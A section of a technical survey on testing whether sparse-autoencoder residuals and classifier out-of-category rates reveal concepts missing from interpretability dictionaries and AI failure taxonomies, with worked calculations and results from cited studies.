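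Scoring also requires a rule for partial success. If the maintainers add "animals" to the definition of environmental harm, that is a redefinition and should count, but an example added only to the longer description probably should not. Forecasters should not submit their forecasts through the repository's feedback form, for the same reason that logged forecasts should stay sealed.

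## Experiments on whether a residual reveals missing concepts inside a model

A repository of written risks has no activations, so its history cannot test the residual. Interpretability researchers can create a substitute history by training a small and a large dictionary on the same model, treating the large one as the later release, and counting the latents that only it contains as additions. The residual passes the test if it was high where the added latents have values above zero. One pair of dictionaries can yield hundreds of additions, while the MIT AI Risk Repository has had one since 2024.

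### Moving latents from a large dictionary to a small one

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The smallest has 768 latents, and each later one doubles in size, up to 98,304. The average squared error falls from 2.72 to 1.14 over that range, while the number of latents active at once stays between 35 and 44. The paper also uses two dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

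Their method, stitching, relies on the fact that a reconstruction is a sum of separate contributions. A researcher can take one latent from the large dictionary, add its contribution to the small dictionary's reconstruction, and measure the change in error. If r is the small dictionary's residual on some input, f is the new latent's value and d is its direction (with length 1), the change is:

‖r − fd‖² − ‖r‖² = f² − 2f(r·d)

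The term r·d measures how much of the residual lies along the new latent's direction. If the small dictionary already captures the latent's content, r·d is close to zero and the error rises by about f², because the stitched dictionary includes that content twice. If the small dictionary misses the content completely, r·d is close to f and the error falls by about f².

Leask and colleagues call a latent from the larger dictionary "novel" if adding it to the small dictionary lowers the error. They call the rest "reconstruction latents", and these mostly repeat what the small dictionary already has. Researchers can still add a reconstruction latent if they remove its counterparts from the small dictionary. Leask and colleagues moved step by step from the 768-latent dictionary to the 12,288-latent one by adding the novel latents, then swapping groups of reconstruction latents for their counterparts.

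Stitching every combination would take too much computation, so the researchers sorted latents by cosine similarity instead. A latent counts as novel if its direction has a similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the small dictionary, or below 0.4 for Gemma. They chose both thresholds after looking at how similarity related to the change in error, and the difference between the two suggests that neither would suit a third model.

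Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 (43%) resemble none of the 768 in the smaller one. Adding these new latents to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. The larger dictionary's error is 18% lower than the smaller one's, so the new latents account for roughly half of the improvement and finer versions of old latents for much of the rest.

Some latents would look novel even if the second dictionary were no larger than the first. When Leask and colleagues compared two dictionaries of the same size, 94% of the latents had a match above 0.7. The other 6% differed by chance in training, which is far below 43%. But other researchers found that only about 30% of latents recur between training runs, so each backtest needs its own same-size comparison.

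The results also depend on how similarity is measured. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can have identical directions but never fire together, or always fire together but have directions at right angles. Their analysis of splitting shows how this could affect a backtest. Suppose one latent splits into four narrower ones that keep its direction but fire on separate inputs. If each has an equal share of the original's squared activation, its firing similarity to the original is √(1/4) = 0.5. A backtest that treats latents with similarity below 0.7 as novel would count all four if it compared firing, but none if it compared directions.

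Leask and colleagues found that the two measures agreed closely in GPT-2, but they calculated this only for pairs with a direction similarity above 0.5. This excludes the least similar latents, which are the ones a gap signal should find.

### The error where a missing latent fires

An appendix to the same paper comes close to testing the residual itself. The 1,536-latent dictionary has a latent for the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the 768-latent dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. Leask and colleagues compared both dictionaries' errors on inputs where this latent fires and inputs where it does not:

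| Dictionary | Squared error, latent inactive | Squared error, latent active | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 latents (lacks "make sure") | 2.703 | 3.292 | 22% |
| 1,536 latents (has it) | 2.225 | 2.518 | 13% |

The pattern is similar on average across all 657 dissimilar latents. The small dictionary's residual is therefore higher where the missing latents fire, as it must be to serve as a gap signal.

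However, the larger dictionary also does worse on these inputs, even though it has the latent. These inputs may be harder for any dictionary to reconstruct, or their activations may be larger. If a dictionary always leaves the same share of an activation unexplained, its squared error grows with the square of the activation's length. Activations about 10% longer would then account for the 22% increase.

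The larger dictionary allows a rough correction, since activation size and general difficulty should affect both dictionaries. Dividing 1.22 by 1.13 leaves an increase of about 8% that the missing latent might explain. This result covers only one latent, chosen as an example, and Leask and colleagues did not control for activation size.

### Problems with treating the larger dictionary as correct

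Leask and colleagues argue against treating the larger dictionary as a truer list of concepts. They trained another sparse autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent directions of a large GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE learned to rebuild each direction from about four of 2,304 simpler ones. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. Many of the simpler directions closely resembled latents in an ordinary dictionary with 3,072 entries.

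Training encourages these combinations because it rewards using few latents at once. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can describe every coloured shape, but it uses two for a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, uses only one, so it is sparser even though it contains no new information.

A combination of old directions can also pass the novelty shortcut. If a direction is an equal mix of four old ones at right angles to each other, its cosine similarity with each is 1 ÷ √4 = 0.5, well below 0.7. If the small dictionary already reconstructed all four parts, adding the combination would raise the error, so stitching would show that it was not new. In GPT-2, latents with low similarity tended to lower the error, so such cases cannot be the norm there. A backtest should still confirm each addition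 by stitching.

The decomposition is incomplete, since the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The unexplained part of the Einstein latent might be specific to Einstein. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also points out that the experiment rebuilds directions without testing how the model uses them, and it criticizes the novelty threshold for cutting a continuous range of similarities in two. Leask and colleagues conclude that no SAE size is right for every purpose, so researchers should try several and choose the one that suits their task.

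Larger dictionaries can keep adding latents even when there is nothing left to find. The survey describes an experiment on artificial data from two clusters in 100 dimensions, where a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents scored better on the usual training objective than the best dictionary with two. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that widening a dictionary refines its categories until every distinct direction in the data has its own latent. Many "revisions" in a very large dictionary would therefore be subdivisions that no list maintainer would want.

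Human labels offer another way to judge dictionary size. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents from CLIP, a model of images and text, to human-annotated concepts. On bird photographs, one type of dictionary matched best at only 512 latents and another at only 256. On more varied scenes, both types scored the same or better as they grew. The scores are corrected for chance matches, which matters because even untrained dictionaries match more concepts when they have more latents.

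The substitute is also partly circular. Both dictionaries learn by reducing reconstruction error, so the larger one will tend to use its extra latents where the smaller one left errors. This guarantees some connection between the residual and the added latents, much as there is between unmatched cases and new categories when maintainers revise a taxonomy to reduce those cases.

### What the residual contains

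Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced a way to divide the residual using only the small dictionary and the model's activations. They collected about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and fitted a linear map from each activation to the residual. The map's prediction is the linear part of the residual, and whatever it fails to predict is the nonlinear part:

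x − x̂ = (Bx + c) + nonlinear part

Here B is a fitted matrix and c a fitted offset. Engels and colleagues write that a linear function of the activation predicts over 90% of the residual's norm and about half of the vector itself. The first figure refers to the token-to-token variation in the residual's squared length that the prediction explained, which ranged from 70% to 95% across all their dictionaries. For the vector, the scores ranged from 15% to 72% and were lower for larger dictionaries. The vector scores are averages over coordinates with different variances, as the survey notes, so "about half" is not a share of the total error.

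Splitting the residual into linear and nonlinear parts might help a gap signal because the two parts probably have different causes. Engels and colleagues model the residual as a mixture of unlearned features, dense structure and errors introduced by the dictionary. A linear map can predict an unlearned feature whose direction is nearly at right angles to the others. The dictionary's errors are harder to predict linearly because they depend on its nonlinear encoder. Most missing concepts should therefore be in the linear part.

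Their experiments modestly support this. A new dictionary trained on the linear part left 54% of its variance unexplained, while one trained on the nonlinear part left 59%. Descriptions of the first dictionary's latents were also about five percentage points better at predicting when the latents fired. In the middle layers, the linear part shrank as dictionaries grew while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant, as expected if new latents came mainly from the linear part.

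They also tested the method on artificial activations made from a dictionary's own reconstructions, so that they knew every feature. They deleted latents to simulate missing concepts and added noise to simulate the other two sources of error. The estimates for dense structure and introduced error correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the noise they were supposed to measure. When they built the activations from random directions instead, the method failed even without noise. It therefore seems to depend on the missing features being arranged like the learned ones.

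Much of the residual may never become a latent at any size. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted this curve to the share of variance left unexplained:

unexplained variance = 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of latents)^−0.317

With 16,384 latents, the formula gives a residual of 31%, and the constant makes up about 60% of that. With a million latents, the residual is 22%, and the constant makes up 85%. The constant is extrapolated beyond the dictionary sizes anyone has measured, so it does not prove that a floor exists. But if the fit is roughly right, most of the residual in a dictionary of ordinary size does not consist of concepts that a larger dictionary would capture.

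The tokens that small dictionaries reconstruct badly are mostly the ones that larger dictionaries reconstruct badly too. This is a concern for anyone planning to rank inputs by their residual, because many of the highest-ranked tokens would remain difficult after new latents are added.

A low residual also does not show that a dictionary has found the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of dictionary on artificial 100-dimensional activations, built from 3,200 known features with about 20 active at a time. Each dictionary had exactly 3,200 latents. Three of the four types explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features.

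In an experiment from *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), a dictionary that contained exactly the true features had a higher reconstruction error than trained dictionaries whose latents mixed those features together. This happened when the dictionaries could use fewer latents at once than the data required. A new release could therefore have a smaller residual but a worse set of concepts than the previous one.

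The residual also weights everything by variance, which may have little to do with importance. The survey describes an experiment that split a model's representation of a concept into a small component, with 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. Replacing the small component with that of another concept brought the other concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for replacing the remainder. If a dictionary missed the small component, its residual would hardly change.

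### Curved concepts

Some concepts do not fit the single direction that a latent represents. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined how Llama 3.1 8B represents days of the week, colours, ages and temperatures. They found that the activations for each lie along a curved shape, with similar values close together. Moving an activation along the path from Wednesday to Thursday changed the model's answers smoothly, so the shape affects behaviour.

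A dictionary can represent a curve with a few latents that together span the space containing it, or with many latents that each cover a short stretch. Bhalla and colleagues found that real dictionaries mix the two inefficiently, with several latents covering the same stretch. In artificial data with known curves, dictionaries represented the curves compactly only when about the right number of latents were active at once. Allowing too few split the curve into fragments, and allowing too many produced redundant latents.

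A simple circle shows what this does to a backtest. Suppose that a model represents the days of the week on a circle, and that a dictionary covers it with N evenly spaced latents but can use only one at a time. The share of variance it leaves unexplained is:

1/2 − sin(2π/N) ÷ (4π/N)

With three latents this is 29%, and with six it is 9%. If the larger dictionary places its three extra latents midway between the old ones, each is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbour, so the cosine similarity is 0.5. The shortcut would classify all three as novel. Stitching would give the same result, because each would lower the error on the inputs where it fires. A high residual would have correctly predicted three additions, even though the only concept on the circle was there before they were added.

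The error in this example comes from curvature and strict sparsity together. If two latents could be active at once, a dictionary of three would reconstruct the circle perfectly. Even with only one active at a time, the error approaches zero as more latents cover the curve. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* therefore cautions that curvature alone does not imply a permanent residual.

A researcher could separate such cases from real gaps by looking at groups of latents. Bhalla and colleagues find the groups that cover one curve using statistics on which latents fire together and which rarely do. If an addition joins an existing group, it should count as a refinement.

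### Dictionaries trained on one subject

A dictionary's training text also limits what it can learn. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but a dictionary with 34 million latents had features for only about 60% of them. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites this case and argues that a dictionary trained on general text uses most of its latents for common patterns.

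Dictionaries trained for two Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 medical questions and answers explained about 15% to 20% more variance than general-purpose dictionaries of the same size. The medical dictionaries had latents for infectious mononucleosis and the sense of taste, while examples from the general dictionary included the words "often" and "get". The medical dictionaries also left a smaller residual, and a linear map predicted less of it.

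This fits the idea that missing concepts are in the linear part of the residual. When the training text included more medicine, the medical concepts entered the dictionary and the linear part shrank. Some of the gain may also come from the simpler format of the data. Most of the examples were exam questions in a uniform layout, which O'Neill and colleagues chose so that the dictionary would need fewer latents for the structure of the text.

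Dorrell offers a way to detect unfamiliar text without training a second dictionary. An optimal dictionary must satisfy conditions on how its latents relate to one another and to the residual. For example, no latent should fire only when another one does. Real dictionaries satisfied these conditions on their training data and increasingly failed them as the test data became less like it. Maintainers could at least take a failure as a warning that the text goes beyond what the dictionary was trained to represent, though a change in how often familiar concepts occur together might also cause one.

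### Training a second dictionary on the residual

The most direct way to find out whether a residual contains missing concepts is to try to learn them from it. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) do this with SAE Boost in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*. They freeze a general dictionary, run it on text from one domain, and train a second dictionary to predict the first one's residual. The second dictionary has 1,024 latents, about five of which are active at a time. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs.

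They tried chemistry, Russian text and United Nations debates, using one dictionary for Qwen 2.5 7B and another for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column below is the improvement divided by the variance that the first dictionary had left unexplained:

| Text | Model | Variance explained before | Variance explained after | Share of residual recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Qwen | 57.1% | 71.6% | 34% |
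| Russian | Qwen | 45.5% | 72.5% | 50% |
| UN debates | Qwen | 69.3% | 77.4% | 26% |
| Chemistry | Llama | 55.1% | 70.2% | 34% |
| Russian | Llama | 65.7% | 71.3% | 16% |
| UN debates | Llama | 66.8% | 75.6% | 27% |

The recovered part affects the model's predictions. Replacing Qwen's activations on Russian text with the first dictionary's reconstruction gave a prediction loss of 4.7, and adding the second dictionary lowered it to 2.1.

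The new latents also seem to be specific to their domains. With enough training, adding a second dictionary changed the explained variance on general text by less than 1%, but second dictionaries trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could reduce it by up to 31%. The new latents had low similarity to the old ones. Koriagin and colleagues list five chemistry latents with their closest matches in the first dictionary, and the one for hydrogen chemistry was matched to a latent for personal relationships.

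Results for seven languages in Qwen provide a rough backtest of the residual across whole domains. Japanese had the largest residual, with 65% of its variance unexplained, and the second dictionary recovered 53% of that. Dutch had the smallest, at 43%, and the second dictionary recovered 41% of it. The seven languages ranked in nearly the same order on both measures, although German had the lowest share recovered (39%) and only the second-smallest residual. Languages with larger residuals therefore generally had a larger learnable share, not just more noise.

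The pattern is less clear in Llama. Russian text and UN debates had almost equal residuals (34% and 33%), but the second dictionary recovered much less of the Russian residual. The seven languages are also an easy test, because anyone who knew the first dictionary was trained on mostly English text could have guessed that Japanese would be near the top. A useful signal would have to find gaps that are harder to guess.

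Adding 1,024 latents directly to the old dictionary, and training only those, explained as much variance as SAE Boost or slightly more, but with more latents active at once. The similarity is expected because new latents in a frozen dictionary also learn to correct its errors. For Qwen, retraining the entire dictionary on the domain text, without adding latents, explained 83% to 85% of the variance in all three domains, but performance on general text fell from 72% to between 45% and 52%.

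The old dictionary was thus large enough for each domain, but its latents represented other things. A maintainer could correctly infer from the high residual that concepts were missing, but not that the list was too short. SAE Boost also missed some recoverable structure, since it reached 72% in chemistry while a retrained dictionary of the original size reached 84%.

A second dictionary trained on the residual of general text would be a useful extra control. Any 1,024 additional latents would probably recover something, and it is unclear how much of the 26% for UN debates is specific to diplomacy. Koriagin and colleagues report that descriptions of the new latents predicted firing better than descriptions of the old ones, with average scores of 0.75 and 0.67. But they tested the new latents on chemistry and the old ones on general text, so the difference may come from the text.

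*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a small experiment on images in which the location of the gap is known. The method reconstructs a vision model's activations from a list of named concepts and uses additional latents for whatever the list leaves out. When the list covered only parts of the face, the error from the named concepts was 1.47 times as large in the background of a photograph as in the face, compared with 1.02 times for another method. The residual was higher where the list had no concepts, as expected, but this is less surprising because the method had learned from masks showing where each facial concept was.

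### Ranking inputs by their residual

Most of these experiments start from a known addition or domain and then look at the residual. A maintainer has to start from a high residual without knowing what is missing. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether this works. The appendix by Leask and colleagues comes closest, but it reports average errors without ranking any inputs.

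The test could use existing dictionaries and run as follows:

1. On one set of documents, identify the novel latents in the larger dictionary, requiring both low similarity and a lower error after stitching.
2. On a second set, rank every token by the small dictionary's residual, without using the larger dictionary.
3. For each novel latent, compute the ROC area for how well the ranking separates tokens where it fires from tokens where it does not.
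4. Repeat the calculation among tokens whose activations have similar lengths.

Scoring each latent separately is important. About 40 latents are active on each token in the 1,536-latent dictionary, and 43% of its latents are dissimilar to those in the smaller one. If the test checked only whether any novel latent was active, most tokens might pass, and the ranking would do little to distinguish between tokens.

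Comparing tokens whose activations have similar lengths would test whether the signal only detects large activations. Some of the signal would probably remain, because Engels and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 9B, activation length predicted the size of the residual much less well than the full activation did. They also excluded the first 200 tokens of each text, which are easier for dictionaries to reconstruct, and a backtest should do the same.

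The ranking should then be tested on two sets of latents that do not represent gaps: reconstruction latents that fire about as often and as strongly as the novel ones, and latents that look novel in a second dictionary of the same size. If the ROC area is just as high for these, the residual reflects difficult text or accidents of training. Suvorikova and colleagues resample whole documents to estimate uncertainty when comparing dictionaries. That method would suit this test too, because neighbouring tokens are not independent.

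The work of Engels and colleagues also suggests that if missing concepts are mainly in the linear part of the residual, ranking tokens by the length of that part should give a higher ROC area than ranking them by the length of the whole residual. Both rankings need only the small dictionary, so a maintainer could use whichever did better.

Even a good ROC area might not make the ranking practical to read. Suppose that a missing latent fires on one token in 1,000, and that the top 1% of the ranking contains 5% of those tokens, five times as many as chance would give. The precision for that latent would be:

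precision = (0.05 × 0.001) ÷ 0.01 = 0.5%

A person reading the top of the list would find the missing concept in one of every 200 tokens. Grouping the high-residual tokens by the direction of their residuals might help, since tokens that share a missing concept should have similar residuals.

The shared training objective favours the residual, so a poor result would be strong evidence against using it as a gap signal. A good result would be weaker evidence that the residual can find gaps in concept lists that people write. To test this, a researcher could replace the novel latents in step 3 with concepts that people had already labelled in the text and that the small dictionary lacked.

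## Experiments on failure taxonomies whose missing categories are known

Failure taxonomies describe behaviour and have no residual, so the remaining gap signals are the out-of-category rate, novelty and disagreement. Researchers can test these signals on artificial revisions by hiding a category from a finished taxonomy, rebuilding the taxonomy from a small sample of its cases, or letting software revise its list of categories many times. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have scored all three signals in this way on an AI failure taxonomy. The evidence comes from studies that each cover part of the test, and some of these studies are from other fields.

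### Hiding a category

A hidden-category test needs a taxonomy and a set of cases that people have already labelled with it. It could run as follows:

1. Remove one category, along with any mention of it in the definitions of other categories. Remove its cases from the records that the novelty score uses for comparison.
2. Have the classifier label new cases twice, once with the full list and once with the shortened list, offering "other" both times.
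3. Record what share of the hidden category's cases go to "other" and where the rest go.
4. Compare novelty and disagreement on the hidden cases with the same measures on cases whose category is still listed.
5. Repeat for every category.

The run with the full list matters because classifiers make many errors even when no category is missing. In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,821 records of agents playing text games, shopping and planning trips, each annotated with the failures that mattered most. They told GPT-4.1 at which steps a failure occurred and asked it to name the type. It chose the annotated type 56% of the time. Its accuracy was not always higher when it had fewer types to choose from: it was lowest in travel planning (37%), which had four types, and highest in a science game (70%), which had 15.

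The test also has to specify how the classifier can reject the whole list. *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) deletes the correct label and tries two ways of allowing rejection. One adds "none-of-them" to the options, and the other leaves the options unchanged but tells the model to answer "none-of-them" if nothing fits. A backtest should use whichever method the taxonomy's maintainers use.

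Language models have often failed to reject every option when all of them were wrong. In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024), most of the models tested, except GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, consistently failed to choose "none of the above" when it replaced the correct answer. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, gave 28 models exam questions from many subjects and found that accuracy fell by 30% to 50% when "none of the above" was correct. The drop was 15% in mathematical reasoning but 48% in business ethics. Sorting failures into categories is probably more like answering the ethics questions, since no calculation can prove that every category is wrong. Newer models may do better.

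Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, measured the problem using a taxonomy with an actual "other" category. They had Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, sort news reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories. Of the reports that human coders had placed in "other", the model put only 42% there. It classified 30% as assassinations, 12% as terrorism and 6% as conventional attacks, and spread the rest over the remaining categories.

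Losses on this scale can hide a real gap. Consider again 200 cases a month with an ordinary out-of-category rate of 1%, and suppose that four unmatched cases trigger a warning. If a missing category accounted for another 2% of cases and all of them went to "other", the warning would be triggered in about 85% of months. If only 42% of them did, it would be triggered in about 50%.

The cases that do reach "other" may be the wrong ones. The model's F-measure for "other" was 0.404, which together with a recall of 0.42 implies a precision of about 0.39:

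cases labelled "other" ÷ cases that belong there = recall ÷ precision = 0.42 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 1.08

The number of reports the classifier marked as out-of-category was almost right, but about six in ten of those reports belonged in an existing category. The sample contained similar numbers of reports from most categories, so the proportions would differ in everyday news. Still, a plausible out-of-category rate doesn't prove that the classifier found the unmatched cases, so a maintainer should read some of the reports it marked.

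The written rules caused part of the problem. The original entry defined "other" mainly as whatever did not fit elsewhere. Tai and Li changed it to cover events that are outside every named category or whose reports give too little information about the perpetrator and target. They also limited "assassination" to killings in which the report indicates that someone singled out the victim. On new reports, the F-measure for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. Editing the definition of "other" can therefore change the out-of-category rate, so a backtest has to keep that definition fixed or score the releases before and after the edit separately.

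Catch-all categories can also attract too many cases. In a second test, on statements about European Council summits, the catch-all was "descriptive", for statements that give nobody credit or blame. The model used it 70 times, and 29 of those statements belonged in other categories. The instructions conflicted on statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do.

A broad named category can absorb a missing one completely. *ProbeAgent* (2026) sorted failures of AI agents with a fixed list and had software group them by what went wrong. The fixed category "incomplete" held 264 failures, which the software spread across 163 groups. For example, its descriptions distinguish between an agent that keeps planning a necessary call without making it and one that hands a customer to a human and skips the closing steps. As with the Zika articles in MeSH, none of these differences would raise the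 out-of-category rate. However, the groups average fewer than two of these failures each, so most are probably too narrow to justify their own category. A maintainer would need to find the few groups that keep growing.

### Tuning on some hidden categories and testing on others

A novelty threshold tuned on some hidden categories should be tested on different ones, just as one tuned on early releases should be tested on later ones. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) does this for a different task, identifying which language model is running a coding agent. It treats 16 of its 24 models as known and eight as unknown, using four of the unknown models to tune the detector and the other four for the final test. Balanced accuracy, which covers both naming known models correctly and recognising unknown ones, was about 80%.

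The same design would work for MAST, a 2025 list of 14 ways multi-agent systems fail. A researcher could hide four of the categories, tune the threshold on two of them and test it on the other two, then repeat with different splits. Because MAST is public, the classifier should predate the list so that the hidden categories can't have leaked into its training data.

Training a classifier on the listed categories may not help it detect missing ones. *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification* (2025) tested Llama 3 on sorting requests to a bank into known types or "unknown". Fine-tuning on the known types improved classification, but detection of unknown requests remained limited because the training data contained none.

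Known and hidden categories also need separate scores. *MOSLD-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which new text categories appear at later stages of testing, reports them separately. A baseline that never updates its list of categories typically scores over 90% on the known ones. If 5% of cases came from new categories, a classifier that scored 90% on the known ones could miss every new case and still be right about 86% of the time overall.

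### Rebuilding a taxonomy from a sample

Hiding one category leaves the rest of the list unchanged, but real early releases usually lack several categories at once. To simulate an early release, a researcher can take a small sample of cases and keep only the categories found in it. The remaining cases are then treated as later arrivals, and any new categories among them as additions.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, provide the numbers for such a test. They collected 3,211 failed runs in which several language models debated a question or a programming task over at least two rounds, and they built a taxonomy from the failures. To see how much data the taxonomy needed, they drew samples of different sizes, ten times each, and counted the labels that appeared. Fifty runs were enough to find all six parent categories and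 all 11 child categories. The 26 labels that they call leaves took longer:

| Runs in the sample | Leaf labels found | Labels missing, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% | 5.0 |
| 200 | 91.9% | 2.1 |
| 500 | 95.4% | 1.2 |
| 2,000 | 99.2% | 0.2 |

The quick recovery of the 11 child categories is less impressive because they are common. According to the detailed definitions, they are subdivisions of the three most common leaf labels: premature consensus, sticking to a wrong framing after a correction, and failures by a moderator. Even the rarest of the 11 occurred in 153 runs, so a sample of 50 would miss it only about 9% of the time.

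The curve mostly reflects how common each label is. If a label occurs in k of the 3,211 runs, the chance that a sample of n runs contains it is approximately:

1 − (1 − n ÷ 3,211)ᵏ

Misreading a tool's output occurred in 14 runs. A sample of 50 runs has about a 20% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 500 has about a 91% chance.

This makes the design a hard test for a gap signal. The first 50 runs would lack about five labels, and roughly three of these would appear in the next 150. But these labels are missing because they are rare, so they would add few unmatched cases. Misread tool output, for example, would average less than one case in those 150 runs. In a real taxonomy, a category may instead be missing because the failure is new, and it could soon become common.

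Withholding a whole type of task would better imitate the arrival of a new product. Failures to handle edge cases appeared in 28% of the runs on one coding benchmark but 3% of the runs elsewhere. Calculation errors appeared in 26% of the finance runs and 3% of the others. A researcher could draw the first sample without the coding runs, then add them and check whether the gap signals rose.

The signals would have to count individual errors instead of runs. Pitre and colleagues assigned about 15,000 labels, or almost five per run. A run with an unlisted failure would nearly always contain a listed one too, so few runs would count as unmatched.

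The main limitation is that all 26 labels came from the full set of runs. Pitre and colleagues counted how often known labels appeared in a sample, which is easier than inventing the labels from that sample. A team with only 50 runs might have combined sycophancy with premature consensus, or never noticed that it was a separate problem. The percentages are therefore probably upper bounds on what such a team would find. They also cover only additions, since labels in a fixed set are never split, merged or redefined.

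Rebuilding the taxonomy from scratch would remove this limit. It should be affordable, since the model calls to build and apply the taxonomy on all 3,211 runs cost roughly $13 to $24. People also removed redundant labels by hand, and someone who had not seen the final list would have to repeat this for each sample.

The same study includes a check on whether annotators force errors into the available categories. For 200 failed runs, annotators described what had gone wrong before they saw the taxonomy, and the team then matched their descriptions to it. Of the errors they described, 93.4% matched a detailed label and 98.1% matched at least a parent category. The 6.6% that matched no detailed label give an out-of-category rate from annotators who had no list to choose from. Most of those errors still fitted a parent category, which suggests that any gaps are mainly missing subcategories. The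 team may still have matched descriptions too generously, so a backtest should have someone outside the team do the matching.

### Letting software revise the taxonomy

Software that writes taxonomies can produce real early releases, which samples can only imitate. AdaMAST, from several of the researchers behind MAST, writes a new list of failures for each system. Cemri and colleagues argue that no fixed list can anticipate failures specific to one system's roles and subject matter.

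The four models check each list by labeling five new records per round. They must reach coverage of at least 0.70 and an average kappa of at least 0.75. If they don't, the software can edit the list and try again, for up to five rounds.

This check has two weaknesses. Each round uses only five records, so an unlucky selection could trigger edits to a good list. The kappa target also applies to broad areas of failure, so a list can pass even if the models confuse codes within the same area. In a separate comparison with human experts, the models' labels matched the experts' with a kappa of 0.725 for broad areas but only about 0.34 for detailed categories.

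After deployment, a stall in the agent's score over ten rounds of search triggers a revision. In the 97-round run on olympiad maths problems, the revisions came at rounds 29, 78 and 92 and retired more codes than they added. Of the 28 codes in use midway through the search, 12 no longer matched any failures by round 92. A simple count of how often each code occurs might predict such removals.

The agent's score jumped at rounds 69 and 89, each time after a revision, but Cemri and colleagues caution that this is not causal evidence. The first jump came 40 rounds after the previous revision, and any jump after round 29 would have followed a revision. The codes that seem to have guided both improvements were also already in the list before the revisions.

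Software like this could log every edit for a backtest, along with the labels before and after it. Cemri and colleagues analysed 203 complete records of taxonomies being generated, far more histories than any human-maintained AI taxonomy offers. During generation, 181 of the taxonomies shrank, 15 grew and seven stayed the same size.

The flaw is that the signal often triggers the edit, the same circularity as in ATLAS, the system that sorts software projects. In AdaMAST's first check, a signal that combined agreement and coverage would have perfect precision and recall even if the models had labelled the records at random. Pitre and colleagues built similar rules into their method. They treated failures that matched no label as candidates for new labels, so the out-of-category rate would predict additions. They also subdivided any label with more than 600 entries, so category size would predict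 splits.

Researchers could avoid this by giving half of the failure records to the software that edits the list on a fixed schedule, and computing the signal only from the other half. Unmatched cases in the second half might still cluster where the software added categories, but the setup would no longer guarantee it. Some revisions should also take place when the signal is low, to show how often the software makes changes anyway. An edit should count as a needed revision only if it improves labelling on a third set of cases. Otherwise the backtest would reward a signal for predicting unnecessary edits.

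### Disagreement caused by instructions, cases and annotators

When agreement is low, AdaMAST edits the list. This makes sense only if the list caused the disagreement, and a study of maths problems shows how to check that.

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) studied a failure in which a model notices an important detail and then drops or misuses it. Claude Sonnet 5 checked 12 models' answers to maths problems in 11 languages for this failure, and native speakers reviewed 179 of the answers. Claude and the reviewers almost always agreed on whether an answer was correct (κ = 0.932), but they agreed on whether it showed this failure only slightly more often than chance would predict (κ = 0.093).

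Most of the disagreement between Claude and the human reviewers came from their instructions, which gave different definitions and examples, so the taxonomy did not need another category. When Beesetty gave Claude the reviewers' instructions, its agreement with a second group of native speakers rose from 0.147 to 0.636. The disagreement might have led a maintainer to drop the category as too vague, but the second group agreed fairly well with the first, with a kappa of 0.659 once "unclear" answers were left out.

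Some of the disagreement came from faulty data. Two problems had lost an essential clause in the Bengali and Chinese translations, so the reference answer no longer matched the question. In the round containing those problems, Claude reported the failure 4.18 times as often as the native speakers did, compared with 1.17 times elsewhere. When disagreement is concentrated in a few cases, maintainers should check those cases before editing the list.

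The study also found that half of the failures showed evidence of more than one category, and the classification program chose the first match. Depending on the order in which it checked the categories, the same failure type accounted for between 26% and 76% of all failures. Measuring disagreement may not reveal this overlap, because annotators who check categories in the same order could agree perfectly. Recording every category that fits before choosing one would reveal it.

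Changing the instructions while keeping the cases the same gives a direct estimate of how much disagreement the wording causes. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) randomly assigned crowd workers one of two versions of the coding rules for the same 20 texts. It measured disagreement with Gini impurity, the chance that two randomly drawn labels for the same text differ. Clearer rules and examples reduced this from 0.42 to 0.29, a drop of about 31%. The remaining disagreement could come from ambiguous texts, careless workers or faults in the rules that the clearer version did not fix.

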